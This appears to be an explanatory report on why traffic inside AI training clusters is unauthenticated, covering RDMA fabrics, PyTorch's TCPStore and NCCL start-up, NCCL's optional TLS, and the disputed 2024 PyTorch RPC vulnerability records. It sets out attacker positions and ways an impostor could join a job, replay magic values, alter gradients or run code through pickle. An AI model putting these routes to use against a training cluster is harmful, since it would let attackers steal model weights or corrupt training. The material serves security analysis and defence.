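# Unauthenticated communication inside AI training clusters

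## What is a training fabric, and who could be on it?

A training fabric, also called the back-end network, is the fast internal network that links the machines of an AI training cluster. While a large language model trains, thousands of processors use it to exchange intermediate results, including the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and gradients (the corrections that each round of training makes to those numbers). By default, the software and network cards that carry this traffic do not cryptographically verify which machine sent a message or encrypt its contents. This practice comes from supercomputing, where one owner usually ran the whole cluster and cared most about speed. Cloud providers now rent the same kind of network to unrelated customers, and some companies extend it across several buildings, so it now matters in practice who can get onto such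 a network and what they could do there.

### Why training needs a network

A single graphics processor (GPU) is too small and too slow to train a large model. According to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the traffic that language models generate, a model with 100 billion weights fills about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Training typically needs four to ten times that, because the gradients, the optimizer's records and the intermediate results also need room. Each NVIDIA B200 GPU in the 504-GPU cluster that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) documents has 192 gigabytes of memory. By the tutorial's deliberately crude estimate, a single GPU would take more than three years to train a model of only 1.3 billion weights on a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text.

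Developers split the work across GPUs, and how they split it determines what data the GPUs exchange. In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the GPUs must combine their gradients before each update. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, so GPUs must send each other activations, the intermediate results that pass from one layer to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, which requires an exchange several times per layer. Many jobs also shard the weights, so that each GPU stores only a slice and collects the missing slices from its peers shortly before it needs them. Large jobs combine several of these methods.

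A distributed job runs as a set of processes, each of which has a number, called its *rank*, and usually drives one GPU. NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, gives each GPU in a group of n a unique rank from 0 to n−1 (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Demystifying NCCL*). The ranks exchange data through *collective operations*, in which every member of the group takes part. In an all-gather, each rank contributes a piece of the data and receives the whole. Sharded jobs use this to reassemble their weights. In an all-reduce, each rank contributes an array of numbers and receives the sum of all the arrays, position by position. Data parallelism uses this for gradients.

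Suppose that four GPUs have each computed a gradient of four numbers:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Rank 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Rank 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Every rank after the all-reduce | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

In the simplest method, each GPU would send its array to the three others. NCCL often uses a ring instead, in which each GPU sends only to its right-hand neighbour and the array travels in four pieces, each a single number in this example. For the first column, rank 0 sends its 1 to rank 1, which adds its own 3 and sends 4 to rank 2. Rank 2 adds its 2 and sends 6 to rank 3, which adds its 4 and now has the total, 10. Three more hops carry the 10 to ranks 0, 1 and 2, which copy it. The other columns go round at the same time, each starting from a different rank, which keeps every link busy.

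With k GPUs and an array of M bytes, each GPU sends 2(k−1)/k × M bytes. In this example, that is 1.5 times the size of the array, compared with three times for the simple method. Avesani and colleagues put the gradient of a small model with 128 million weights at about 256 megabytes, so each GPU in a ring of eight sends about 448 megabytes per update.

The scheme depends on every participant doing its part correctly. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*, the reference page for these functions, requires all ranks to make the same call with the same count and data type, and warns that a job may otherwise hang, crash or corrupt its data. The warning is about programming mistakes, but it also suggests how much each rank relies on the others.

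### The three networks of a GPU cluster

A cluster has more than one network, and only some of its traffic crosses the fabric. Oracle, which rents out GPU clusters through its cloud service OCI, distinguishes three networks in Nikhil Shetty's engineering post *Securing OCI InfiniBand SuperClusters*.

The front-end network connects the machines to storage, to other cloud services and, in some cases, to the internet. It carries incoming training data, outgoing checkpoints (saved copies of the model), logs, monitoring data and administrators' sessions. The back-end network connects the machines to each other and carries the training job's own traffic. The accelerator interconnect covers the shortest distance, joining GPUs inside one machine or across a few machines through links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. It lets one GPU read and write another's memory almost as if it were its own.

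The 504-GPU cluster, for example, has 63 machines with eight GPUs each. NVLink connects the GPUs inside each machine, and InfiniBand connects the machines. Storage has a separate network that runs RoCE, so the back end's fast protocols can also be used outside it.

Engineers assign work to GPUs so that the most frequent exchanges travel the shortest distance. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025), which describes Meta's own version of NCCL, reports that tensor-parallel traffic stays within the high-bandwidth links, while data-parallel exchanges span the outermost and slowest part of the network. The fabric therefore mostly carries gradients, activations at the boundaries between pipeline stages, and, in sharded jobs, pieces of the weights. An attacker who can see only the back-end network misses much of the activity inside each machine but still sees this important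 data.

A training fabric can be very large. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a Meta network that joins GPUs in several neighbouring data-centre buildings into a single RoCE fabric, and reports measurements of failure recovery on it with 98,000 GPUs. Oracle has announced a cluster of up to 800,000 GPUs across multiple data centres (Zeichick, 2025, *OCI redefines top-level AI performance with Zettascale10 and Acceleron*), though this is the design's maximum size, as given by the vendor at a product launch.

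### RDMA, InfiniBand and RoCE

On an ordinary network, data pass through the operating system at both ends. The processor has to interrupt its other work several times and copy the same data repeatedly, as NVIDIA explains in its introduction to the subject. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) avoids most of this. A program first registers a region of memory with its network card, which can then move data between that region and a remote machine's memory without involving the remote processor. With an extension called GPUDirect RDMA, the card reads and writes GPU memory directly. When NCCL uses RDMA, the receiving side sends a short message with the address of its buffer and a memory key, the number that a remote machine must present to use that buffer. The sender's card then writes straight into the buffer. However, *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a design for a programmable network card, notes that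 traffic which bypasses the operating system also bypasses its access controls.

InfiniBand is a network built for RDMA from the start, with its own cards, cables and switches. Many supercomputers use it because its delays are short and predictable, at about 500 nanoseconds per switch according to Oracle. A central controller, the subnet manager, discovers the machines, gives them addresses and configures the switches and cards. It sits on the fabric it manages, so its commands travel over the same cables as all other traffic. Oracle says InfiniBand's designers planned for many users inside one trusted organisation, not for hostile customers.

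RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) transfers data the way InfiniBand does, but over Ethernet, the technology used in most office and data-centre networks. The first version worked only within a single Ethernet segment. RoCE v2 wraps each message in the internet's standard packet formats (UDP and IP), so ordinary routers can forward it between segments and buildings. Oracle chose RoCE for its first large clusters partly because many engineers already know how to run and secure Ethernet. This familiarity also helps eavesdroppers, since Avesani and colleagues point out that standard packet-inspection tools can often capture and analyse RoCE v2 traffic.

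### Authentication, integrity, confidentiality and segmentation

People often call a cluster network "secure" or "isolated" without saying whether they mean authentication, integrity or confidentiality. Authentication lets the receiver verify who sent a message. In the four-GPU example, rank 1 would need proof that the 1 it received came from rank 0. Integrity means that nobody can alter a message on the way without the receiver noticing. If someone changed that 1 to a 9 between rank 0 and rank 1, all four ranks would end up with 18 as the first column's total, so comparing their results would not reveal the change. Confidentiality means that only the intended recipients can read a message. In practice it requires encryption, which RoCE v2 does not provide by itself; *RoCE BALBOA* notes that the headers and contents are exposed.

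Segmentation is a different kind of protection. It governs which machines can reach which others, and switches can enforce it without any cryptography.

A network can have strong segmentation and none of the other three. When a customer rents four machines on Oracle's InfiniBand fabric, for example, Oracle puts them in their own partition. Every packet carries a 16-bit label called the partition key, which works much like a virtual LAN tag on Ethernet. The switches drop any packet whose label does not fit the port where it enters or leaves, so if the configuration is right, another customer's machine cannot send packets into the partition. But all four machines use the same label, so a receiver can see that a packet belongs to the group but cannot use the label to verify which machine sent it. The label also does not show whether someone changed the packet's contents along the way, and it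 does not hide them from a person with access to the cable.

Segmentation can also depend on an unverified identity. Oracle's controller assigns machines to partitions by a hardware identifier on the network card, and the company's engineers found that a customer with administrator rights could change that identifier. Oracle had to add its own control to close the gap. Encryption does not replace segmentation, because a machine that can reach a port can still flood it with traffic, even if it cannot read what others send there.

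### Five positions an attacker could hold

What an attacker could achieve depends first on where they are. The five positions below are not ranked, and an attacker may hold two at once or move from one to another.

A *network outsider* can reach a job's ports over an ordinary network but controls no machine in the cluster. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a supercomputer into four zones. The access zone, where users log in, connects to the organisation's wider network or to the internet. The machines that do the computing typically connect by plain Ethernet to the access zone and to the zone from which administrators run the system. If the rules on traffic between these zones are too loose, malware on an office laptop could, without touching the training fabric, reach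 a port that a training job opened so that its ranks could find one another at start-up.

A *local user* has an unprivileged account on a machine that the job also uses. Shared research clusters give out such accounts on purpose, because most of them serve several projects and user communities, as Guo and colleagues observe. An attacker could get one by stealing a student's password. Containers, which package programs so that several can run side by side on one machine, can also put an attacker in this position. *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes an NVIDIA option for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, that gives every container requesting an RDMA card access to the same one. An intruder in one container would then share a network card with somebody else's training job.

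A *member node* is a machine inside the job, or inside its partition, on which the attacker has administrator rights. The attacker might get these rights through a tampered software package that the training job installs with full privileges, or through an operating system flaw that lets a local user take over the machine. A dishonest administrator already has them. The attacker needs only one machine, which is easier to get in a large job. At eight GPUs per machine, a job on 98,000 GPUs runs on about 12,000 machines. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, so operators must also keep adding repaired and replacement machines, any of which could be compromised. Firewalls at the edge of the cluster do not help against this attacker, who already has the right partition label and a legitimate place on the network.

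A *co-tenant* is another customer with administrator rights on machines attached to the same fabric. Becoming one requires no break-in, because some clouds rent "bare metal", whole physical machines without a layer of the provider's software between the customer and the hardware, to anyone they accept as a customer. Often little besides the provider's segmentation separates a co-tenant from a neighbour's job. Oracle advises assuming that tenants in a bare-metal cloud can and will probe the network cards. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) describes direct memory access by key as suited to trusted clusters but risky in public clouds, where a leaked key or a careless configuration could let one tenant read or corrupt another's data.

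A *link observer* can copy or alter traffic at a cable or a switch. This could be a technician with access to the cabling, or an intruder who has taken over a switch and uses its built-in function for copying traffic to another port. The position is hard to reach inside a locked hall, but more plausible when the fabric leaves the building, as Meta's does. Salpekar and colleagues keep each full copy of the model within one building and let the copies exchange gradients across buildings, because that exchange tolerates delay best. Someone who tapped the fibre between two of these buildings during normal training would therefore see mainly gradients.

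## What do PyTorch and NCCL check before a machine joins a job?

By default, neither PyTorch nor NCCL verifies a machine's identity before it joins a training job. The machine needs a few addresses and numbers, but most are easy to guess or available to anyone who can reach the job's ports. NVIDIA recently added an NCCL option that requires a secret key, but it doesn't cover RDMA, which most large jobs use to send gradients between machines.

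A small job might run on two machines, A and B, with eight GPUs each. Each of its sixteen processes has a rank, from 0 to 7 on machine A and from 8 to 15 on machine B. Before the processes can exchange gradients, they must find one another, agree on which process has which rank and connect their network cards.

| Step | What a newcomer needs | Who can obtain it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher | The address and port of the meeting point, and sometimes a job ID | Anyone who can see the job's settings or guess them |
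| TCPStore | The server's address and port | Anyone who can reach the port |
| Process group | A rank and the total number of ranks | Anyone, since ranks count up from 0 |
| NCCL unique ID | Access to the TCPStore | Anyone who can reach the TCPStore or watch its traffic |
| NCCL bootstrap | The unique ID and a rank | Anyone who has obtained the unique ID |
| RDMA connection details | A listening address and a "magic" number | Members of the job, and anyone who can watch its start-up traffic |

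### The launcher, the TCPStore and the process group

A developer, or a scheduler such as Slurm, starts PyTorch's launcher on both machines, and each launcher starts eight processes. Each launcher needs the number of machines in the job and the address of a meeting point, usually a port on machine A. The simplest method is for the developer to number the machines in advance. Alternatively, the launchers present a job ID at the meeting point and divide the ranks among themselves. The ID distinguishes jobs that use the same meeting point. It does not have to be hard to guess, and people often use the job's name or number.

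The launchers count machines without verifying which machines have joined. If the job expects exactly two, an unauthorized machine that presents the right ID before machine B does can take B's place. PyTorch also supports elastic jobs, whose size may vary between a minimum and a maximum so that training can survive a failure. When another machine tries to join an elastic job that is below its maximum, the launchers stop the processes, renumber them and restart with the new machine included. The scheduler may well have authenticated the person who submitted the job, but the launchers do not use that to authenticate each other.

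Next, a process on machine A runs the TCPStore, a small server that stores values under names. The other processes connect to it, write the values their peers need and wait for the values they need. Recent versions of PyTorch open each connection with a fixed number from the public source code, which helps the server drop programs that connected by mistake. The server requires no password, and any client can read, overwrite or delete any value because the server does not track which client owns it.

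Each process then joins a process group, PyTorch's term for a set of ranks that carry out collective operations together. The process supplies its own rank and the total number of ranks (sixteen here), both taken from settings that the launcher passed on. PyTorch gives the other ranks no way to confirm the rank that a process supplies.

### PyTorch's own warning

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as released with version 2.6.0, describes the distributed features as meant for internal communication only and not built for untrusted networks. It names c10d, the library that contains the process groups; RPC, which lets one process ask another to run a function; and the TCPStore. According to the policy, these components have no authorization protocol, send messages unencrypted, "accept connections from anywhere", and execute the work they receive without checks. The policy concludes that anyone with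 access to the network can run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user running PyTorch. Those privileges normally include access to the model's weights and training data.

This warning applies most literally to RPC, which exists to run functions for other machines. An RPC port that serves every caller gives each of them control of the user's account. Many training jobs never start RPC, and the TCPStore only stores and returns values. But some other PyTorch functions send Python objects between ranks in a format called pickle, and loading a pickled object can run code that the sender chose. Someone who could insert data into such an exchange could therefore run their own code. The policy does not separate these cases, so it is better evidence of how little PyTorch promises than of what an attacker could do to each component.

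The policy gives performance as the reason for the missing protection. That reason is strong for gradients, which fill the network for weeks, but weaker for start-up messages, which are few and small, although a very large job opens many connections at once. PyTorch also lists the use of its distributed features among the topics it does not consider vulnerabilities. A reported remote-code-execution flaw tested that position in 2024.

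### The NCCL unique ID and the bootstrap

The sixteen processes can now exchange short messages through the TCPStore, but NCCL has not yet connected them. NCCL does not launch processes, and it relies on the application, here PyTorch, to give them the information they need to connect. Rank 0 gets a unique ID from NCCL, a 128-byte value that includes a random 64-bit number and the network address where NCCL is listening on machine A. PyTorch writes the ID to the TCPStore, and the other fifteen ranks read it there. Every process then calls NCCL's initialisation function with the same ID, as Hu and colleagues explain. The sample code in *Setup*, NVIDIA's guide to preparing NCCL, instead distributes the ID using MPI, a messaging standard from supercomputing.

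The unique ID is the closest thing to a secret in the default start-up. An attacker can't realistically guess its 64 random bits. But PyTorch stores the ID on a server, the TCPStore, that answers every client, and sends it across the network unencrypted. So the ID stays secret only as long as an attacker can't reach the TCPStore. NVIDIA leaves it to the application to secure this exchange, and PyTorch relies on the network to do that.

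Each process then connects to the address in the ID and sends the random number, its rank, the total number of ranks and its own address. NCCL's code on machine A checks that the number is correct, that every process gives the same total and that no two give the same rank. Once all sixteen processes have connected, it sends each one the address of its neighbour in a ring, and the processes pass the remaining details round that ring. NVIDIA calls this stage the bootstrap.

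If a process cannot connect because the other side is not ready, NCCL retries up to 34 times over about 60 seconds, according to NVIDIA's *Environment Variables*. When more than 256 ranks share one unique ID, NCCL spaces out their reports, by default at 7,000 messages per second. At that rate, the 98,000 ranks in the Meta job Salpekar and colleagues measured would need 14 seconds to report through a single ID. Any cryptographic check at this point would add work for the process that receives the reports.

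The existing checks are meant to catch mistakes, but they also limit an impostor. A job of sixteen ranks has no room for a seventeenth, so a stranger must take the place of a genuine rank. If the stranger claims rank 9 and the real rank 9 also reports, NCCL finds the duplicate and start-up fails with an error, so the stranger doesn't join unnoticed. However, somebody with the ID can use the same check to stop a job from starting, and the error would look much like an ordinary configuration mistake.

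Bootstrap messages may also cross a different network from the gradients. NCCL sends them over one of the machine's ordinary IP interfaces, giving priority to those whose names begin with "ib", which usually belong to InfiniBand cards. If the fabric has no IP interface, the bootstrap can run over the front-end network, where a network outsider may be able to reach it. The operating system normally picks the port numbers, which makes a narrow firewall rule difficult to write. NVIDIA tells users to run NCCL over a secure network, for both the bootstrap and the high-speed traffic.

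### The exchange of RDMA connection details

Two network cards cannot use RDMA until each has the other's details. In a ring that runs through all sixteen ranks in order, only the hops from rank 7 to rank 8 and from rank 15 back to rank 0 pass between the machines. The other fourteen hops stay inside a machine and normally use NVLink. NCCL usually builds several rings, so a real job of this size has more than two RDMA connections.

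To set up each RDMA connection, the two ranks first open an ordinary TCP connection. They use it to exchange the network addresses of their cards and the numbers of their queue pairs, which are the endpoints of the RDMA connection. They also send each other the address and memory key of a small buffer for control messages. Each rank then configures its card with the details it received. The only check on the sender is the magic number at the start of the TCP connection, so a card will connect to whichever queue pair the message specifies.

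These exchanges can happen after training has begun. NVIDIA says that since version 2.22, NCCL by default connects two ranks only when a collective operation first needs the connection. An attacker who missed the start of the job may therefore get another chance.

On InfiniBand, the newcomer's port must also belong to the right partition. NCCL uses the first partition key in the port's table unless the operator chooses another. According to *Environment Variables*, AMD's guide to its version of NCCL, operators have been able to specify the key by its value since version 2.31, and NCCL does not connect if the port lacks that key. The subnet manager fills in the table, so this is the first check that the newcomer's software cannot pass just by claiming to meet it. If the partitions work as intended, the check keeps out a co-tenant in another partition, but not a member node.

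### What the magic value is for

A "magic" number identifies the type of a message or file. When one NCCL process opens a TCP connection to another, it first sends a 64-bit magic value. If this isn't the value the receiver expects, the receiver drops the connection and keeps waiting.

Suppose two jobs share a machine. The first job closes a port, and the operating system gives the same port to the second. A slow process from the first job then connects to it. Without a check, the second job could accept the process as one of its own ranks and hang or crash. If the jobs use different magic values, the second job rejects the connection. AMD gives this as the reason for setting a value for each job, saying it can "reduce accidental cross-talk" between unrelated workloads that share machines and ports.

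Bootstrap connections use the random number from the unique ID as their magic value. The connections that set up InfiniBand and those of NCCL's plain TCP transport use a constant from the library's source code unless the operator sets another value. Every copy of the library has the same constant, so the default does not distinguish one job from another. AMD suggests deriving a value from the job's number in Slurm. This solves the problem of stray connections, but the value is not secret, because Slurm assigns job numbers in sequence and, in its usual configuration, shows them to all users. If the operator enters an invalid value, the library prints a warning and goes back to the constant, which would be a serious flaw if the value were a password rather than a label.

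Choosing the magic value at random does not make it authenticate the caller either. The caller sends the value itself, unencrypted, so a link observer can copy and reuse it. In an authentication protocol, the caller proves that it knows a secret without revealing it, for example by using the secret to compute an answer to a fresh random challenge. A recorded answer is then useless for the next challenge. Like a partition key, the magic value is also the same for every member of the group, so it does not identify the sender. It also does not protect the contents of later messages.

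### What the RAS monitoring service listens on

NCCL processes also open ports for monitoring. Since version 2.24, NCCL has included RAS (reliability, availability and serviceability), a service that operators can query to check the health of a running job. NVIDIA lists it as on by default. It listens for queries on port 28028 of "localhost", which only programs on the same machine can reach.

A network outsider therefore cannot query RAS in its default configuration, but a local user can, because the operating system normally lets every account on a machine connect to localhost. NVIDIA describes access to the machine as the restriction and mentions no password. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* adds RAS checks for GPU inventory, driver versions, memory errors, NVLink status and the consistency of NCCL's settings across the job. What a local user could learn from these checks would help in planning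 an attack, but it does not include weights or gradients.

The operator can also make RAS listen on an external address so the cluster's head node can query it. NVIDIA warns that this "has security implications that should be considered". Anyone who can reach that address gets the same view as a local user.

The localhost setting applies only to these queries. Each NCCL process runs a RAS thread, and according to NVIDIA, these threads connect to one another over TCP/IP to collect information. In the example job, some of those connections must run between machines A and B, so an operator who wants to control all of NCCL's network traffic has to account for them too.

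### NCCL's optional TLS encryption

NVIDIA now offers an optional authentication check for part of this traffic, using TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that also protects websites. The option appears in NVIDIA's guide to NCCL 2.32 (copyright through 2026) but not in the release notes for 2.31.2, so NVIDIA probably added it in 2.32.

Turning on TLS in NCCL takes two steps, usually done by different people. Whoever builds NCCL must select OpenSSL 3, a widely used encryption library. If they leave the setting empty, the build won't include TLS. The application must then give every process in the job the same secret, called a pre-shared key, before it requests the unique ID or starts any of NCCL's networking.

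After that, two processes that open one of NCCL's TCP connections begin with a TLS handshake. Each proves to the other that it has the key, and they derive fresh encryption keys for that connection. A caller who has only the unique ID and the magic value can no longer complete the connection. Someone observing the link can no longer read messages sent over the connection, and the receiver can detect any change to them.

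NVIDIA requires a key of at least 32 bytes and asks for one with high entropy, meaning it is hard to predict. A long but predictable phrase would be a poor choice, because somebody who records a handshake can test guesses against the recording on their own computers without contacting the job again. The key must also be a text string, and one made of 32 random hexadecimal digits has 128 bits of randomness, which is still far too many to guess.

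If an application supplies a key but NCCL cannot set up encryption, NCCL returns an error instead of continuing unencrypted. This happens when the library has no TLS support, when it cannot load a compatible version of OpenSSL, or when the key is invalid. The error stops the job, so the operator can fix the problem. If NCCL fell back to unencrypted traffic, the operator could believe for months that the protection was working. A job that never supplies a key still runs unencrypted.

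#### What it covers and what it leaves out

The encryption covers traffic that passes through NCCL's own TCP sockets, including the bootstrap and other coordination, the plain TCP transport, and any NCCL service that uses the same sockets. If a cluster's network cards do not support RDMA, NCCL also sends gradients over plain TCP, as Hu and colleagues describe. In that case, TLS protects the gradients that travel between machines.

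On a typical large training fabric, TLS does not protect the gradients. NVIDIA excludes InfiniBand and other RDMA traffic, NVLink, shared memory, direct data paths between GPUs, and plugins that bring their own transport, which some cloud providers supply for their own network cards. In the example job, TLS would protect the messages that rank 7 and rank 8 use to set up their connection, but the gradients would then cross the cable unencrypted. Protecting them requires other technology, such as encryption in the network card.

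Even the connection details are only partly hidden. During training, a receiving rank sends its buffer address and memory key in short messages over RDMA, outside TLS, so someone who can watch the fabric can still collect memory keys, though not the first ones, which TLS hides. The main benefit of TLS on an RDMA cluster is that a process without the TLS key cannot take part in the bootstrap or introduce its own network card as a member of the job.

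TLS in NCCL also doesn't protect PyTorch's launcher, TCPStore or RPC traffic, so a network outsider who could reach those ports before can still reach them. It also requires the operator to get a key to all sixteen processes before NCCL starts. Putting the key in the TCPStore would expose it in the same way as the unique ID. It would be safer to use a secrets service that authenticates each machine before sending it the key.

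#### One key for the whole job

Every process has the same key, which shows that a caller belongs to the job but not which rank it is. An attacker on a member node can read the key from the training process's memory and use it to pose as any other rank that is opening a connection. TLS therefore helps much more against a network outsider or a link observer than against a member node.

NVIDIA also tells applications to keep the key unchanged until the job ends, since processes with different keys may be unable to reconnect. But NCCL can drop a rank and continue with the rest, as in an example in AMD's *Creating a Communicator* where the remaining ranks form a new group without rank 1. If the operators removed that rank because they suspected a break-in, the excluded machine would still have a valid key, and they would have to stop the whole job and restart it with a new key. Most exclusions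 follow hardware faults, where it does not matter that the machine keeps a valid key, but a job that runs for months will probably replace many machines under a single key.

#### Whether PyTorch turns it on

PyTorch 2.6.0 came out in January 2025, before NCCL had this option, and so could not have used it. Later versions can use it only if their copy of NCCL includes TLS, which the default build does not, and something supplies the key before PyTorch requests a unique ID. NVIDIA's instructions assign both tasks to the people who build the library and write the application. The instructions do not specify whether NVIDIA's ready-made packages include TLS.

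The key applies to the whole process, so a training script could in principle set it before PyTorch first uses NCCL, if both use the same copy of the library. An operator can also test for TLS by supplying a key. If the job starts without an error, its copy of NCCL has TLS, because NCCL would otherwise refuse to continue. Unless somebody has checked, it is safest to assume that a PyTorch job runs with NCCL's encryption off.

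### TLS in PyTorch's Gloo backend

PyTorch has offered TLS for longer for other traffic, the collective operations that the Gloo library carries out, mainly between CPUs. PyTorch can use Gloo in place of NCCL or alongside it. Gloo usually runs over unencrypted TCP, but an operator can select a version with TLS.

Gloo uses certificates, whereas NCCL uses a shared key. Each Gloo process loads a private key, a certificate, and the certificate of the authority that the operator trusts to sign certificates. This takes more work because someone has to run the authority and issue the certificates, but each machine can have its own private key, so an intruder who steals one does not get the others. The certificate still does not prove which rank a process holds.

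Gloo's TLS option, the older of the two, has had little effect on large training jobs because they use NCCL for their GPU traffic. A job that uses both libraries would need to configure TLS separately in each. Even then, Gloo's processes learn one another's addresses through the TCPStore, which sends them unencrypted.

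## Was the 2024 PyTorch remote-code-execution flaw a vulnerability?

Nobody disputes that a process able to reach PyTorch's RPC framework can make the machine at the other end run code. When a researcher reported this as a critical flaw in 2024, PyTorch's developers answered that RPC exists to run code for other machines. The public record of the flaw lasted less than four months. The developers have a good case that running a peer's code is not a defect in itself, but a weaker case for never checking that the caller is a peer. Their case is weakest for the TCPStore, which listened on every network interface even when an operator had given it a private address.

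The record was an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international catalogue that numbers publicly known vulnerabilities so that everyone can refer to the same one. Authorised organisations, including software makers and bug bounty companies, issue the numbers. Entries usually come with a severity score from 0 to 10. Five of them matter here:

| Entry | Software | Published | Initial score | What happened next |
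|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-5480 | PyTorch RPC | 6 June 2024 | 10.0 | Issuer rejected it, 2 October 2024 |
| CVE-2024-48063 | PyTorch RemoteModule | 29 October 2024 | 9.8 | Several parties dispute it |
| CVE-2024-7804 | PyTorch RPC | 20 March 2025 | 9.8 | Issuer rejected it, 1 April 2025 |
| CVE-2025-47277 | vLLM, through PyTorch's TCPStore | 20 May 2025 | 9.8 | vLLM changed its code |
| CVE-2025-34351 | Ray | 27 November 2025 | 9.3 | Issuer rejected it, 2 December 2025 |

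### How a critical flaw became a rejected record

The researcher reported the flaw on 12 April 2024 and received a $1,500 reward, according to Arghire's article in the trade publication SecurityWeek, *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft*. Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software, issued the CVE number and published the entry on 6 June. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-5480* (2024) shows a score of 10.0, the maximum. That score assumes the attacker can reach the service over a network and needs no account, user mistake or special conditions.

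Suppose machine A uses RPC to get a result that only machine B can compute, because B holds that part of the model. A process on A serializes a function and its arguments, meaning it packages them as a string of bytes. A process on B unpacks the bytes, runs the function and returns the result. The framework accepts any function because developers write their own. The caller can therefore also name one of Python's built-in functions, some of which run any text they receive as code. The original CVE text, which survives in the change history of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), described the flaw as a lack of restrictions on what B will run.

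Advisories disagreed about which version fixed the flaw. Huntr's text listed versions "prior to 2.2.2" as affected, while Arghire also included 2.2.2. Benatto (2024) at Red Hat recorded 2.2.2 as the fixed version in *CVE-2024-5480 python-pytorch*. In *PyTorch's torch.distributed.rpc framework security update advisory*, the Korean security company AhnLab told users to install 2.2.3 or 2.3.1. Version 2.2.3 may never have existed, since the list of PyTorch releases in *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024), an entry in the open vulnerability database OSV, goes straight from 2.2.2 to 2.3.0.

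Probably none of these versions fixed anything. In *Bug#1072969*, his report for the Debian Linux distribution, Bonaccorso (2024) looked through the changes up to 2.2.2 and could not tell where the fix was. He warned a colleague not to trust CVE descriptions. A later report described the same behaviour in version 2.3.1, and the security policy that came with 2.6.0 in January 2025 still described the distributed features as running whatever they receive. Version 2.2.2 was the newest release when the researcher reported the flaw, so it may have been listed only because it was current, and other advisories then repeated it as a fix.

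Bonaccorso first classed the problem as "grave". On 1 October 2024 he closed it as a non-issue, citing PyTorch's policy and the developers' objection, and hoped that the CVE would be rejected too. Huntr rejected the CVE the next day. The notice gives no reason beyond stating that the issuer had rejected or withdrawn the entry, and a rejection can mean several things, from a duplicate number to a finding that no vulnerability exists. The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require issuers to explain why they reject a published record, but the rules do not apply to earlier decisions.

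Fedora, another Linux distribution, built PyTorch without the distributed features, so its package did not include the exposed code. Tom Rix, who maintained the package, therefore closed the ticket, Benatto's *CVE-2024-5480 python-torch* (2024), as not a bug.

### Two similar reports

Four weeks after the rejection, CVE-2024-48063 was published about the same design. It concerns RemoteModule, a PyTorch feature that places part of a model on another machine and uses RPC to run it there. According to its description, several parties dispute the entry because the behaviour is intended. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* calls it a non-issue that should probably be rejected like its predecessor, yet lists PyTorch 2.6.0 as vulnerable and unfixed, with an urgency of "unimportant". These labels are compatible if Debian means that the behaviour is still there and that Debian does not intend to change it.

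CVE-2024-7804 again concerned the RPC framework, but the reported flaw was in how it unpacks a function rather than in which functions it will run. The function arrives in the pickle format, so code can run as soon as B unpacks it. A list of permitted functions would therefore not have been enough to fix the flaw in the first report, because an attacker's code could run before PyTorch compared the function with the list.

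Huntr published this entry on 20 March 2025 and rejected it twelve days later. According to GitLab's copy of the advisory, *CVE-2024-7804* (2025), it was withdrawn because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch". The severity score fell from 9.8 to 2.6 on the day of the rejection, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025). The new score is based on an attack that needs an account, help from a user and difficult conditions, and that causes no loss of confidentiality. Those requirements reasonably describe a well-isolated job, but the claim about confidentiality is hard to accept because the attacker's code could normally read the model's weights.

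### vLLM and the TCPStore's listening address

vLLM is an open-source program for serving models, which means running trained models to answer users' requests. It does not train them. CVE-2025-47277 matters for training because the exposed component was PyTorch's TCPStore, which training jobs also use at start-up.

One vLLM option let machines share stored intermediate results for text a model had already processed. To set this up, vLLM started a TCPStore with an IP address the operator had chosen, intending to expose the service only on a private network. But as GitLab's advisory explains, PyTorch used that address only to tell clients where to connect. The server listened on all of the machine's network interfaces. On a machine with one private and one public interface, both accepted connections unless a firewall blocked them. vLLM also unpickled objects that arrived through this service,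 so a stranger who reached the port could run code.

Three parties, including Tencent's Zhuque Lab, independently reported the problem, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*. OSV's *GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv* (2025) limits the flaw to one transfer option used with one of vLLM's engines, so few installations were exposed. Someone also reported the listening behaviour privately to PyTorch, whose developers said it was intentional. Tenable's *CVE-2025-47277* records that vLLM then worked around it by making the TCPStore listen only on the private interface from version 0.8.5.

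vLLM's developers did not regard this as the end of the matter. Their guide, vLLM's *Security*, warns that PyTorch can open a TCPStore on all interfaces even when vLLM runs on a single machine, and advises users to treat any use of PyTorch's distributed features as insecure by default. So two projects looked at the same behaviour, and one called it intentional while the other published a critical advisory and changed its code.

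### Does PyTorch's argument hold?

PyTorch's defence is that RPC exists to run code for other machines, and that the documentation says so and warns against using it on untrusted networks. On this view, operators are responsible for keeping the network private. If they do, only trusted machines can call the service, so the software works as designed and there is no flaw.

#### RPC exists to run code

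This is true, and it answers much of what the two RPC reports alleged. A framework that could not run developers' own functions would be of little use. The direction of the attack also helps PyTorch's case. The reports describe a worker process attacking the master process that started the job, but the same user normally starts both from the same script. That user gains little by having an uncompromised worker run code on the master.

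An intruder who has taken over one worker gains much more, because RPC would let them move to other machines in the job. An outsider who can reach the port over the network gains the most, because they started without an account on the machine.

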